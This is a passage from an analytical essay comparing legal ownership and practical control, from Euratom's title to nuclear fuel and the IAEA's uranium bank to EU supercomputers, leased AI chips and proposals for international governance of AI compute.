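Chapter 8 gives the Community only one administrative tool, the financial account, and the Agency has never operated it. Without it, the closest thing to an inventory of Community property is the safeguards accounts. The Commission would keep these anyway, and they record the Community's material together with everyone else's.

The remaining power is the owner's right to recover its property. Mathijsen wrote that Euratom could reclaim unauthorised exports, but this was a legal opinion, and he cited no case in which Euratom had done so. Inspections had begun only the year before he wrote.

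The Lingen shipment shows how little an ownership claim might achieve. The uranium was in the United States without authorisation, and it was presumably Community property unless the factory was processing it for a foreign customer. To reclaim it as owner, the Community would have had to prove its title under American law against whoever had received the shipment. If it had succeeded, some low-enriched uranium would have returned to Germany, but the factory would still have had a system that let uranium leave the country unnoticed, which the Commission could address under Article 83.

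A claim based on title would be more useful against someone not bound by the Treaty, such as a foreign trader who had knowingly bought stolen plutonium, because the Commission cannot send that trader a warning or appoint an administrator to run the business. The Community would still need a foreign court to accept its claim and foreign police to find the plutonium.

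## Is control lost when public title is given up?

Euratom's powers suggest that it could control nuclear fuel without owning it, but it has never tried this in its own member states. The United States has tried it since 1964, when the government stopped requiring public ownership of all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and Britain has since the end of 2020, when Euratom's title to material there ended.

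### American fuel becomes private

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of all fissionable material in the country. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies run reactors under licence but kept the fuel in public ownership. Section 52 made "special nuclear material" government property and provided compensation for private owners, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the US Code. The term covered roughly the same substances as Euratom's special fissile materials. Under another section, the government held title "at all times" to any of this material that a licensed facility used or produced. Companies therefore had to lease the fuel for the reactors they owned.

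The 1954 Act gave two reasons for regulating this fuel. First, the government owned it, and Congress found that when the government allowed "the property of the United States to be used by others", it had to regulate that use in the national interest. Second, processing and using nuclear material affected interstate and foreign commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate regardless of who owns the goods. This second reason also covered natural uranium, which private companies could own.

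The US Congress (1964) deleted the first reason and kept the second. Its Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act repealed section 52 and ended any title that the government held solely because of that section. The government presumably still owned the uranium it had enriched in its own plants, so companies that leased this uranium had to buy it to become its owners.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which managed the government's nuclear fuel, drafted the legislation, according to a press release from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1964), which oversaw the Commission in Congress. At the time, the Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. The legislation would first allow companies to own their fuel and later require them to. The Joint Committee considered the proposal at length. Its first hearings lasted three days in the summer of 1963, and their record, *Private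 ownership of special nuclear materials* (1963), has 311 pages. The committee planned three more days for June 1964, but those hearings continued until 25 June, and their record, *Private ownership of special nuclear materials, 1964* (1964), has another 475 pages.

President Lyndon B. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". He promised that the government would keep the control it needed, and said the bill had "complete bipartisan support". Remarks at a signing ceremony are weak evidence that nobody dissented, but he could hardly have said this if the parties had divided over private ownership of plutonium.

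The Act shows why officials thought licensing would be enough. It restated the purpose of the law as government control of the possession, use and production of special nuclear material, "whether owned by the Government or others". Nobody could own, possess, transfer, import or export the material without a licence. Because ownership alone required one, the Commission could regulate even a trader who bought plutonium but never took possession of it. The Commission had to refuse any licence that would harm national defence or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Section 20 provided that nothing in the Act diminished the existing authority to regulate.

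The government could also still take fuel back after giving up title, though doing so became more expensive. Section 10 allowed the Commission to requisition special nuclear material whenever it thought this necessary to carry out the law, but it had to pay just compensation. Suppose the government needed $20 million of uranium that a power company was holding. If the company had leased the uranium, the government could recover it under the lease without paying for the uranium itself. If the company had bought it, the government could still take it but would owe $20 million.

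For power companies, the main change was financial. After 1970 the Commission could supply fuel to power reactors only by selling it, and existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973. The deadline did not cover every type of licence, so the Commission could go on leasing to other users. Suppose a company needs $20 million of enriched uranium for three years and burns a quarter of its value. If it leases the uranium at 5% a year, it pays $3 million in lease charges and $5 million for what it burns. If it buys the uranium with money borrowed at 7%, and the Commission buys back what is left for $15 million, it pays $4.2 million in interest and still bears the $5 million loss. Private ownership costs this company $1.2 million more, but the conditions for running its reactor are the same.

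Private owners could also borrow against their fuel. Congress extended the provision on mortgages and other liens, which had covered only facilities, to special nuclear material. A bank that lent to an American power company could take the uranium as security, under the Commission's supervision, whereas European lenders still had to work out what security they could take under Article 86.

The 1964 Act changed more than title. Lyall Johnson, an official at the Commission, pointed out in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that besides ending compulsory public ownership, it changed the Commission's legal framework and its policies on regulating and distributing the material. If control held up afterwards, the new licensing rules were part of the reason.

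The government also kept the country's only enrichment plants, which gave it another means of control. From 1969 the Commission could enrich a customer's own uranium for a fee, but Congress barred it from doing so for foreign uranium meant for American reactors, to the extent necessary to keep American uranium mining viable. A power company that bought cheap foreign uranium might then have nowhere in the United States to enrich it. The government could therefore influence where fuel came from without owning it.

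### Who got Britain's plutonium

Britain left Euratom in January 2020, but a transition period kept most of the old rules in force until 11 p.m. on 31 December. Under Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), ownership of special fissile materials in Britain then passed from the Community to whoever had the unlimited right of use and consumption under Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty. The new owner was not necessarily the British state or the company storing the material.

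This was largely what Britain had asked for. The UK government's position paper for the negotiations, *Nuclear materials and safeguards issues* (2017), proposed that title should pass to the holders of the right of use, wherever they were established. Lowry's blog post *Nuclear Fission over Euratom exit* (2017) reproduces the relevant paragraphs. The EU published a paper on much the same issues in the same month, according to a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, and by late September the British minister for Brexit was naming nuclear safeguards as an area of progress.

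Britain had also wanted the Community to give up ownership of British companies' material that was in the EU on the day of withdrawal, batch by batch, as it was exported to Britain. The withdrawal agreement's chapter on Euratom has no such rule. A British company with enriched uranium in a French store on that day would apparently have to rely on the ordinary Euratom rules.

The EU also obtained an important exception for material in Britain that belonged to holders in the EU. Take a German power company with 100 kilograms of plutonium at Sellafield, the British reprocessing site. Article 83 makes the company the owner, but it also gives the Community the right to:

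- require the company to deposit the plutonium with the Supply Agency or in a store that the Commission supervises or can supervise
- conclude the contracts for supplying it to anyone in Britain or outside the EU
- exercise "any other rights" that Community ownership would have given it under the Euratom Treaty.

Exports to countries outside the EU also need authorisation from the German authorities. The Community has therefore lost its title to this plutonium but kept an owner's rights over it. The negotiators could arrange this because a treaty can list specific rights and grant them regardless of who owns the material. According to the agreement, the purpose was to protect the common supply policy and the nuclear common market.

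These rights would be hard to enforce. A store under Commission supervision would most likely be in the EU, so a deposit order would probably mean shipping the plutonium out of Britain, which would require British cooperation. The Community would have faced a similar problem with title alone, since owning the plutonium would not have given it access to Sellafield.

By then, EU companies held rights to less of Sellafield's plutonium than before. Lowry lists deals between 2012 and January 2017 in which Britain took over about 8.5 tonnes of foreign plutonium already in the country, mostly from German, French, Swedish and Spanish holders. Ministers and companies described these deals as transfers of "ownership", although the Community owned all of the civil plutonium at the time. In the last deal, the government said it would "gain national control" over more of the plutonium in Britain. It evidently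 thought this control came with the holder's rights, since those were all it could buy.

### The price of title and the price of safeguards

Britain paid nothing for the plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 83 does not mention payment, although Britain had more than 100 tonnes of separated plutonium. By contrast, Article 84 required Britain to reimburse the EU for the Community's safeguards equipment in the country, including the instruments that monitored the plutonium. The price was the equipment's value in the 2020 accounts.

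Companies had already paid for their fuel, and under Article 89 the Community was not supposed to profit from it, so a payment from Britain for it would have been a windfall. But the Community had bought the equipment with its own money.

The British government thought that the end of Community ownership would hardly affect anyone. It had to make regulations because Article 87 would otherwise have survived in British law, with the holder's rights still subject to Euratom obligations that no longer applied. BEIS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Special Fissile Materials (Right of Use and Consumption)* (2018), a note to Parliament from the business and energy department, called this "purely a legislative tidying-up exercise". About 100 organisations in Britain held special fissile materials. BEIS estimated that reading the regulations would cost all of them together between £410 and £3,430,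 or roughly £4 to £34 each, and expected no continuing costs. (The regulations did not last long either, since Parliament's cull of old EU law led to their revocation in 2024.)

BEIS had a reason to make leaving Euratom sound painless, so its reassurance deserves some caution, but its description of the law is more revealing. The department described Community ownership as a "sovereign right" to ultimately dispose of the materials, above companies' normal commercial and property rights. This resembles the German scholars' view that "ownership" was the wrong name for a set of public powers. If they were right, British companies already had ordinary property rights in 2020 and kept them. But Article 83 provides that the material "shall become" the holders' property, which suggests that it wasn't theirs before. The difference could matter in a lawsuit about an old sale, but it didn't affect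 who could use the fuel in January 2021.

Replacing Euratom's safeguards took far more work. Under Article 81 of the withdrawal agreement, Britain had to provide safeguards as effective and extensive as the Community's. BEIS's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019) describes how Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prepared to take over. The ONR built a computer system to process companies' accounts of their nuclear material and send the required reports to the IAEA. By the end of 2018 it had 16 safeguards officers training as inspectors and had recruited four nuclear material accountants. In January 2019 it began to process companies' reports in parallel with Euratom, to find mistakes before it had to work alone.

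The government's final estimate of the ONR's transitional costs was £28 million. An earlier estimate of £10 million had left out the cost of running the system from April 2019 to December 2020. The cost of building a public service is not directly comparable with the £3,430 for reading the ownership regulations, which are short. Still, the figures suggest that the part of Euratom Britain needed to replace was its safeguards system, not its ownership of nuclear material.

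Britain also needed new agreements with the IAEA and with supplier countries. It signed nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, and already had one with Japan. The new safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, when the transition period ended, according to the cooperation agreement the European Commission negotiated with Britain. Conditions that foreign suppliers had attached to material under Euratom's agreements did not lapse when the Community stopped being the owner. Article 82 required Britain to honour them or make other arrangements with the supplier country.

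The industry also feared losing the permissions and contracts that let fuel move, neither of which came from the Community's title. Tom Greatrex, the head of Britain's Nuclear Industry Association, who wanted Britain to stay in Euratom, warned in 2017 that its arrangements would be difficult to replicate in British regulation and in agreements with other countries, according to World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom*. BEIS reported that another industry priority was whether the Supply Agency would reassess its approvals of existing supply contracts in time.

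When Britain left the Treaty, the Community lost title to British companies' fuel and control over it at the same time. Its inspectors no longer had their Treaty rights of access, and its Supply Agency no longer concluded those companies' contracts. Because Britain's departure ended both title and control, this case doesn't show whether giving up title leads to a loss of control. The German company's plutonium at Sellafield is more useful evidence, because there the Community gave up title and negotiated to keep specific rights.

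### Would weaker regulators have managed without title?

Both governments had good reasons to think they could manage without public ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission had been licensing private reactors for ten years when Congress acted, and the ONR was an established regulator. An agency that kept losing track of fuel would probably have fought harder to keep its title. The American case in particular may therefore make ownership look less useful than it would be in a country with weak regulation.

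Suppose 100 companies try to misuse nuclear fuel. A strong licensing system stops 98 of them, and claims based on ownership recover the fuel from half of the rest. Ownership then makes a difference in one case out of 100. If licensing is weak and stops only 60, ownership claims with the same success rate would make a difference in 20 cases, so giving up title would be a serious mistake.

That second figure is probably too high. An owner has to find out that fuel is missing, identify who has it and persuade somebody to enforce the claim. A country whose inspectors miss 40 cases out of 100 is unlikely to do this well. If ownership claims succeeded in one in ten of those 40 cases, title would make a difference in four. Ownership and licensing are poor substitutes for each other because both depend on inspectors and courts.

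The United States government gave up its title and kept control through licences. The closest case to the opposite is France's defiance of the supply rules from 1965 to 1971, when the Community kept its title but lost control over French purchases. The comparison is rough, since France was a powerful state defying a European agency, while American power companies answered to their own government. But it points to the same conclusion as the British case, and no episode in Euratom's history seems to show title preserving control after the other powers had failed.

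### An idle reserve in Kazakhstan

Legal title can matter much more when nobody is using the fuel. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan for member states whose supply of reactor fuel fails. The reserve can hold 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says is enough for one large power reactor to supply a big city for three years. EU power companies would load that much fuel in about 18 days at their 2025 rate.

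The IAEA owns and controls the reserve, and Kazakhstan operates it. Three documents set out the terms: a host state agreement the IAEA signed with the Kazakh foreign minister, a technical agreement it signed with the energy minister, and its contract with the Ulba plant (IAEA). Kazakh law governs safety and security, but the store must also meet the applicable IAEA safety standards and security guidance, and the uranium is under IAEA safeguards.

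The IAEA calls the bank a "supplier of last resort" for member states that cannot get low-enriched uranium on the world market or in any other way, so a country cannot order from it just because its usual supplier has become expensive. Member states must also meet eligibility criteria set by the IAEA's Board of Governors. These conditions would have little effect if the Ulba plant could sell or use the uranium in the meantime.

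| Question | Enriched uranium at an EU power station | The IAEA's reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | The power company | Nobody, until the IAEA releases it |
| Who decides where it goes next? | The company chooses a buyer, but the Supply Agency concludes the contract | The IAEA, under its Board's criteria |
| Who guards it? | The company, under national law | The operator, under Kazakh law |
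| Who bears a fall in its value? | The company | The IAEA |

The important decisions about fuel in a reactor concern its use, and Article 87 leaves those to the holder. The main decision about an idle reserve is when to release it and to whom. This is a decision about disposal, the part of ownership that the Court of Justice, in Ruling 1/78, thought the Community ultimately kept. The IAEA has the right of disposal without having to share the uranium with a holder.

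The plant's operator also knows little that the owner can't find out, unlike a company running a reactor. Uranium in a store sits in cylinders that an inspector can count, weigh and seal. If the operator removed one, the IAEA would have a good chance of noticing, and the operator could not explain the loss as part of normal operations.

The IAEA had to buy its uranium, and a promise from Kazakhstan to supply 90 tonnes on request would have been cheaper. But the promise would have been worth least in a crisis. If uranium became scarce and its price doubled, Kazakhstan would have had a strong reason to sell elsewhere. If the plant went bankrupt, the IAEA might have had to queue with the other creditors. The Brazilian company INB took that risk when it gave up its uranium for a promise of more later. Title to particular cylinders gives the IAEA a much better claim, and any buyer of those cylinders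 would have to wonder whether the seller had the right to sell them.

The IAEA would still depend on Kazakhstan to let the uranium out. If the IAEA approved a request that met the Board's conditions and the Kazakh government refused to let the shipment leave, the IAEA could complain that Kazakhstan was keeping IAEA property and breaking the host state agreement, but it has no police to enforce either claim. The agreement would probably be the more useful argument, because the IAEA negotiated it with the government that controls the border. Kazakhstan also has its own reason to cooperate, because as the world's largest uranium producer it would lose a good deal of trust by keeping somebody else's fuel.

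Nobody has tested this. The first shipment reached the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank in October 2019. The agency's acting head said then that none of its earlier projects had been as complex in legal, operational and logistical terms (AKIpress, 2019). The Kazakh state company Kazatomprom and France's Orano supplied the uranium. The bank formally began operating that December, but the plant had received no requests for the reserve when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

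Kazakhstan is landlocked, so a shipment to most customers would also have to cross another country. The IAEA's Board therefore approved a transit agreement together with the host state agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. Even if the agency kept title to the uranium until delivery, it would still need permission to move it.

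## Who already owns computing power that someone else runs?

The European Union separates ownership from operation for supercomputers, much as the IAEA does for its uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, though the supercomputers are in daily use. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body in Luxembourg whose members are the EU, participating countries and industry associations, owns machines that national computing centres house and run. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* sets out the basic rules.

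### The EU's supercomputers

EuroHPC buys and owns "high-end" supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion operations a second. It must entrust each one to a "hosting entity", an organisation in a Member State that has the facilities to run it. The research centre in Jülich, Germany, hosts and runs JUPITER, one of the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

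The same division applies to newer AI machines. An amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) allowed EuroHPC to appoint hosting entities as "AI factories" if their machines could train large general-purpose models. In March 2026, EuroHPC invited bids to supply such a machine in the Netherlands (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC will own the machine, and a Dutch foundation, Stichting NLAIF, will manage it.

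The division of computing time depends more on who paid for the machine than on who owns it. Suppose a high-end machine costs €500 million to buy and run over its life, of which the EU pays €200 million and the states behind the hosting entity pay €300 million. EuroHPC owns the whole machine, but the EU gets only 40% of the computing time, in proportion to its payment. The states divide the other 60% among themselves. The EU's share of the time cannot exceed half.

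EuroHPC co-owns smaller, "mid-range" machines with the participating states. If the EU pays the maximum 35% of such a machine's cost, EuroHPC owns 35% of the machine and the EU gets 35% of the time on it. EuroHPC's full ownership of the high-end machine therefore gives the EU no extra hours.

EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the EU and the participating states, decides who may use the EU's share. Users must normally be in a Member State or an associated country, and reviewers assess their proposals. Commercial customers pay market prices and may use at most 20% of the EU's share, or 8% of the machine in this example.

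It is less clear whether the board can refuse a user a state has chosen for its own share. Article 16 lets the board set general access conditions for the machines, but refers to Article 17, which deals mainly with the EU's share. The regulation does limit everyone to some extent, because it requires the machines to focus on civilian applications and primarily serve publicly funded research, the public sector and small companies.

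The EU can also ask for direct access in an emergency, or when it considers a case essential for its security and defence, and EuroHPC's executive director must then grant it. This power covers co-owned machines as well as those EuroHPC owns outright, so it doesn't depend on full title.

The hosting entity must provide access while keeping the machine and its users' data secure. The regulation doesn't let it choose who gets the EU's share. But its staff run the machine, so the board's decision to admit or exclude a user takes effect only when they open or close that user's account.

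### What the owner can inspect

Before EuroHPC buys a machine, it signs a hosting agreement with the hosting entity. The agreement must require a certified audit of the machine's running costs and the users' access times. By 31 January each year, the hosting entity must also send the Governing Board an audit report and data on users' access time in the previous financial year.

These reports could show that a laboratory used 3,000 hours too many, but the regulation does not require them to show which model it trained. A hosting agreement could require more, since the regulation lists only what every agreement must cover. The reports are also slow, so if a laboratory exceeded its allowance in January 2026, the board might not find out until January 2027, long after a three-month training run had finished.

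If the hosting entity breaks the agreement, EuroHPC can take it to the Court of Justice. EuroHPC is not liable for damage the hosting entity causes by operating the machine. The duty to prevent harm falls mostly on the operator here, as it does with nuclear fuel.

### When a machine gets old

Euratom's title to fuel has no expiry date, but EuroHPC expects to give up its machines. Starting five years after a high-end machine passes its acceptance test, the board may transfer it to the hosting entity, sell it to somebody else or scrap it. A hosting entity that takes over a machine pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value. If a machine bought for €300 million is now worth €30 million, the hosting entity pays €30 million. The owner therefore bears the fall in value, whereas under the Euratom Treaty the holder bears it.

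The same staff could be running the same machine in the same building the day after the transfer, but the transfer does have one important legal effect. The regulation defines a "EuroHPC supercomputer" as one that EuroHPC owns or co-owns, so the regulation's access rules no longer seem to apply once EuroHPC has given up its title. This reverses the Euratom arrangement, in which the Community's title depends on whether safeguards apply to the material.

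Lawmakers can avoid this by defining the rules' scope differently, and the EU did so for its next generation of computing sites.

### Gigafactories without public title

An AI gigafactory is a planned data centre for developing and running very large AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gives the EU two ways to support one. The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, in which case EuroHPC owns a corresponding part for at least five years. Or it can commit to buying computing time worth up to the same amount. In either case, participating states must at least match the EU's contribution.

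EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), published in July, adopt the second option. A consortium finances, builds and operates each site, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion, and the public bodies pay for computing time over five years. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note prepared for ministers, had already argued for a more industrial and market-driven approach to investments of this size.

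EuroHPC plans to select seven consortia. Four would eventually run sites with the computing power of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and three would run sites with that of at least 100,000. JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000. Bids for the three larger sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027, to give Member States time to complete their budget procedures.

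Under this model, the public bodies will not own the chips they pay to use. Any control the EU has over the gigafactories must therefore come from something other than title, as with natural uranium in the Euratom system, so the gigafactories are a useful test case.

The EU has quite a lot of control on paper. Each site must have a public governance body, made up of representatives of the Commission and the states that help to pay for it. The consortium needs this body's approval before it:

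- gives access to a foreign organisation that might raise security or other strategic concerns
- makes a major change to the site's ownership or finances, or moves critical assets out of the EU
- significantly changes the site's strategic purpose.

These vetoes apply whether the EU buys part of the equipment or only computing time. A part-owner would want similar protection and would also have to write it into a contract, because owning 17% of a data centre doesn't normally let anyone veto its customers.

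The vetoes don't extend to daily operations. The regulation preserves the consortium's "management and operational autonomy", and the tender requires qualified staff of the hosting entity or the consortium's lead company to provide the critical services. The public body will monitor the site's types of users and how the site screens them. It may suggest further measures, but the tender gives it no power to stop a job.

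| Question | High-end machine that EuroHPC owns | Gigafactory under the 2026 tender |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | A hosting entity that EuroHPC selects | A hosting entity that the consortium designates |
| How much time does the EU get? | Up to 50%, in proportion to what it pays | A guaranteed share, in proportion to what it buys |
| Who can refuse a user? | The Governing Board, for the EU's share | The site, which must screen all users; the public body, for sensitive foreign ones |
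| What must the operator report each year? | Audited costs and access times | An audit report and data on the use of the EU's time |
| What happens in the end? | EuroHPC transfers, sells or scraps the machine | The EU's purchase of time expires |

Screening may be hardest where a large cloud company rents part of a gigafactory and resells it. The tender requires the site to screen final users across its entire capacity, "without exception". But it lets the cloud company keep operational autonomy over its part and exempts that company's services from the EU's general sovereignty conditions. The site would have to screen users whose accounts the cloud company manages, which it could hardly do without the company's help.

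Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects more broadly to these companies' role, because the customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable probably include the same technology companies whose dominance in Europe the EU wants to reduce. The article is an opinion piece, but it interprets the exemption correctly.

A guaranteed share of time also doesn't guarantee a user the whole machine when they need it. Training a large model may require most of a site's chips at once, and the tender asks the consortium to arrange this for public users only on a "best-efforts basis", alongside its commercial customers' work. Part-ownership would not have solved this problem, because if EuroHPC owned 17% of a site with 25,000 chips, it would own 4,250 of them and still have to negotiate for the rest.

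The tender's test of foreign control also covers more than ownership. It defines control of a company as the capacity to exercise decisive influence over it, and is based on veto rights, board appointments, and commercial and financial links as well as majority ownership.

### Chips that belong to investors

Private AI developers also use chips that somebody else owns. In January 2026, the American investment firm Apollo announced that its funds were providing $3.5 billion for a $5.4 billion deal. An investment fund, Valor Compute Infrastructure, would buy Nvidia chips and other equipment and lease them to a subsidiary of the AI developer xAI. The lease was "triple-net", which normally means the user pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

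The announcement concerned the financing and left out most of the lease's terms, but American commercial law has rules for equipment leases that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Under Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, the owner may take its equipment back if the user defaults, without a court order if it can do so peacefully. The owner may also leave the equipment in place and make it unusable.

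Article 9 of the same code gives a lender very similar powers over equipment that a borrower has put up as security, even though the borrower owns it. A bank that financed xAI's chips could therefore repossess or disable them after a default without ever having had title. (Either creditor would still have to get into the data centre, and a developer that wanted to be difficult could make that slow.)

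Equipment leases also commonly forbid the user to move the equipment without the owner's consent and let the owner inspect it. The owner wants to know where its chips are and what condition they are in so it can recover them. An inspector can check this by walking along the racks and reading serial numbers, without learning anything about the models the developer is training.

The owner ordinarily has no say over workloads while the user keeps to the lease. Under Article 2A, the owner also warrants that no claim arising from its acts will interfere with the user's enjoyment of the equipment during the lease. The user's position is similar to that of a power company under Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty.

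A lease could prohibit certain kinds of training and treat a breach as a default, but an investor would have little reason to enforce the ban. Suppose a fund buys chips for $100 million and leases them to a developer for five years at $25 million a year. After two years, it learns that the developer has broken the rule. If the fund does nothing, it can expect another $75 million in rent. If it ends the lease, it gets back used chips worth $40 million. Unless it could also recover the lost rent, enforcing the rule would cost it $35 million.

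A public owner might enforce the rule anyway, because it wouldn't own the chips to earn rent. But it would first have to discover the breach, and holding title wouldn't help it do that.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana separates title from operation in another way. According to Meta's October 2025 announcement, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture behind the site and Meta owns 20%. The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. Meta leases the whole site for an initial four years, with options to extend, and manages the property.

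The majority owner has therefore left the use and management of its buildings to the tenant. Meta also guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site has lost too much value, it may have to pay the venture, up to a cap. Euratom's financial account was meant to give the Community similar protection against price changes. In both cases, an owner protected from losses has less reason to care how the user manages the property.

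Blue Owl's funds have one strong form of influence over Meta, because Meta needs a new agreement to stay beyond the periods its lease allows. But this gives the funds a say in whether Meta may occupy the site, and only every few years.

### When the owner also runs the machines

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google generally own and run the servers they rent out. Customers get an account instead of a machine, and the provider can suspend that account.

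In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records and found evidence that supported parts of the report. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

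The terms of service allowed Microsoft to switch off the ministry's cloud services, and its staff could do so remotely because Microsoft ran the cloud. A leasing company would have had to send somebody to the building. Running the cloud also gave Microsoft records of how much storage the ministry used, where that storage was and which AI services the ministry had bought.

But even Microsoft, which owned the servers, ran them and wrote the contract, acted only after journalists had published the story. Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's content. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article.

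Microsoft's ownership of the servers probably made no difference. If it had leased them, its staff could have disabled the same services in the same way. Cloud companies also often rent the buildings that hold their servers. Open Future cites a Commission study which found that data-centre operators in Europe often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The landlord of such a building does not control the cloud customers' accounts and so cannot suspend them.

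The table sorts the powers in these public and private arrangements by what each one depends on.

| Power | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Selling the equipment or passing it on | Title, within limits set by the lease or hosting agreement |
| Taking equipment back or disabling it after a default | Title or a lender's security |
| Preventing relocation | The lease, or the approval rules for gigafactories |
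| Getting a share of computing time | What each party pays, under a regulation or contract |
| Auditing costs and hours | The hosting agreement |
| Approving or excluding users | Access rules or terms of service, which the operator carries out |
| Stopping a job within minutes | Running the machine |

Stopping a job is the power that depends least on legal rights. An operator can stop a job even when the contract forbids it, though it may have to pay damages afterwards. An owner with the legal right to stop the job still has to ask the operator, unless the owner has kept some technical control over the machine.

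## Would title to pooled compute control how it is used?

Most of the best-known proposals for international control of AI chips would leave the chips with their present owners and give an international body powers of licensing, inspection and shutdown. If a proposal has several states buying chips together, its important terms cover who secures the site and who makes the decisions. None of these proposals copies Euratom's ownership rules, so applying Euratom's experience to compute means testing an arrangement they do not contain.

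### Who would own the chips

The most detailed treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, or calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body would then monitor the run and could pause it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this scheme.

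Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. According to the draft's commentary, this "does not require that governments take ownership of chips". Large data centres would stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into somebody else's building and use them remotely. They would then keep title but give up possession, the reverse of the Euratom arrangement.

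The technical body would nevertheless have several powers that people usually associate with owners. It would be entitled to 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips and could refuse the transfer. Nobody could scrap a broken chip without the body's supervision. If the body could not verify what a cluster was doing, the cluster would have to be switched off. In Honoré's terms, the body would not have title, but it would have much of the management of the chips and a veto over their sale and destruction.

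Researchers wrote this draft, and no government has adopted it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text of the same kind, describes its authors as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

Other proposals also rely on controls other than ownership. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines export controls, production quotas, chip registries and hardware that stops after a set number of operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve ways governments could use compute to see, steer or restrict AI development. Of these, the closest to public ownership is a joint project to build very large AI systems.

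People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a version led by the United States, with its allies and the large AI companies as partners. The project would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips and use them to train the most advanced models. Its clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

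Belfield expects the US government to be the main decision-maker, with the other participants consulted or merely notified. Under that arrangement, an ally that paid $20 billion towards a $200 billion project and received title to a tenth of the chips would still have no vote on what the project trains. It could negotiate terms before joining, object afterwards and eventually leave, but a paying partner without title could do the same.

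The closest historical model for full international control went well beyond title. In the 1940s, the Baruch Plan and the report behind it proposed that an international organisation control the raw materials for nuclear energy and carry out all the dangerous activities itself. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One explanation, reported in Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that Moscow saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. Belfield notes that President Eisenhower later suggested an international bank with custody of fissile material. Governments created the IAEA instead, accepting international inspection but not a common custodian.

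### What decides which job runs

Suppose a university wants to train a model on a pooled cluster. An administrator first gives the university's researchers accounts. A researcher then submits a job, which is a program with a request for, say, 20,000 chips for ten days. Scheduling software puts the job in a queue, ranks it by rules the administrators have set, and starts it when enough chips are free. While it runs, the program regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so that a breakdown doesn't waste the whole run.

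At no point does the software check who owns the chips. Six other things determine what the cluster does.

| Lever | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | Inspecting, unplugging or removing chips | Shows little about what the chips are calculating |
| Electricity | Switching off the whole site | Stops permitted jobs as well |
| Administrator accounts | Admitting users, reading logs, stopping jobs | A dishonest administrator can alter the logs |
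| Job queue | Deciding who gets how many chips, and when | Users can describe their jobs falsely |
| Firmware, the basic software built into the chips | Limiting their speed or their links to other chips | The site can refuse to install an update |
| Cryptographic keys | Locking data, or withholding a licence that the chips need to run | A licence works only on chips designed to require one |

An international body that holds only title to pooled compute starts without the means of control that the operator, the chip's manufacturer and the host state have. The operator normally controls user accounts, the job queue and day-to-day access to the site. The manufacturer usually holds the secret key needed to issue firmware that the chip will accept. The host state can send police to the site or order the power company to disconnect it.

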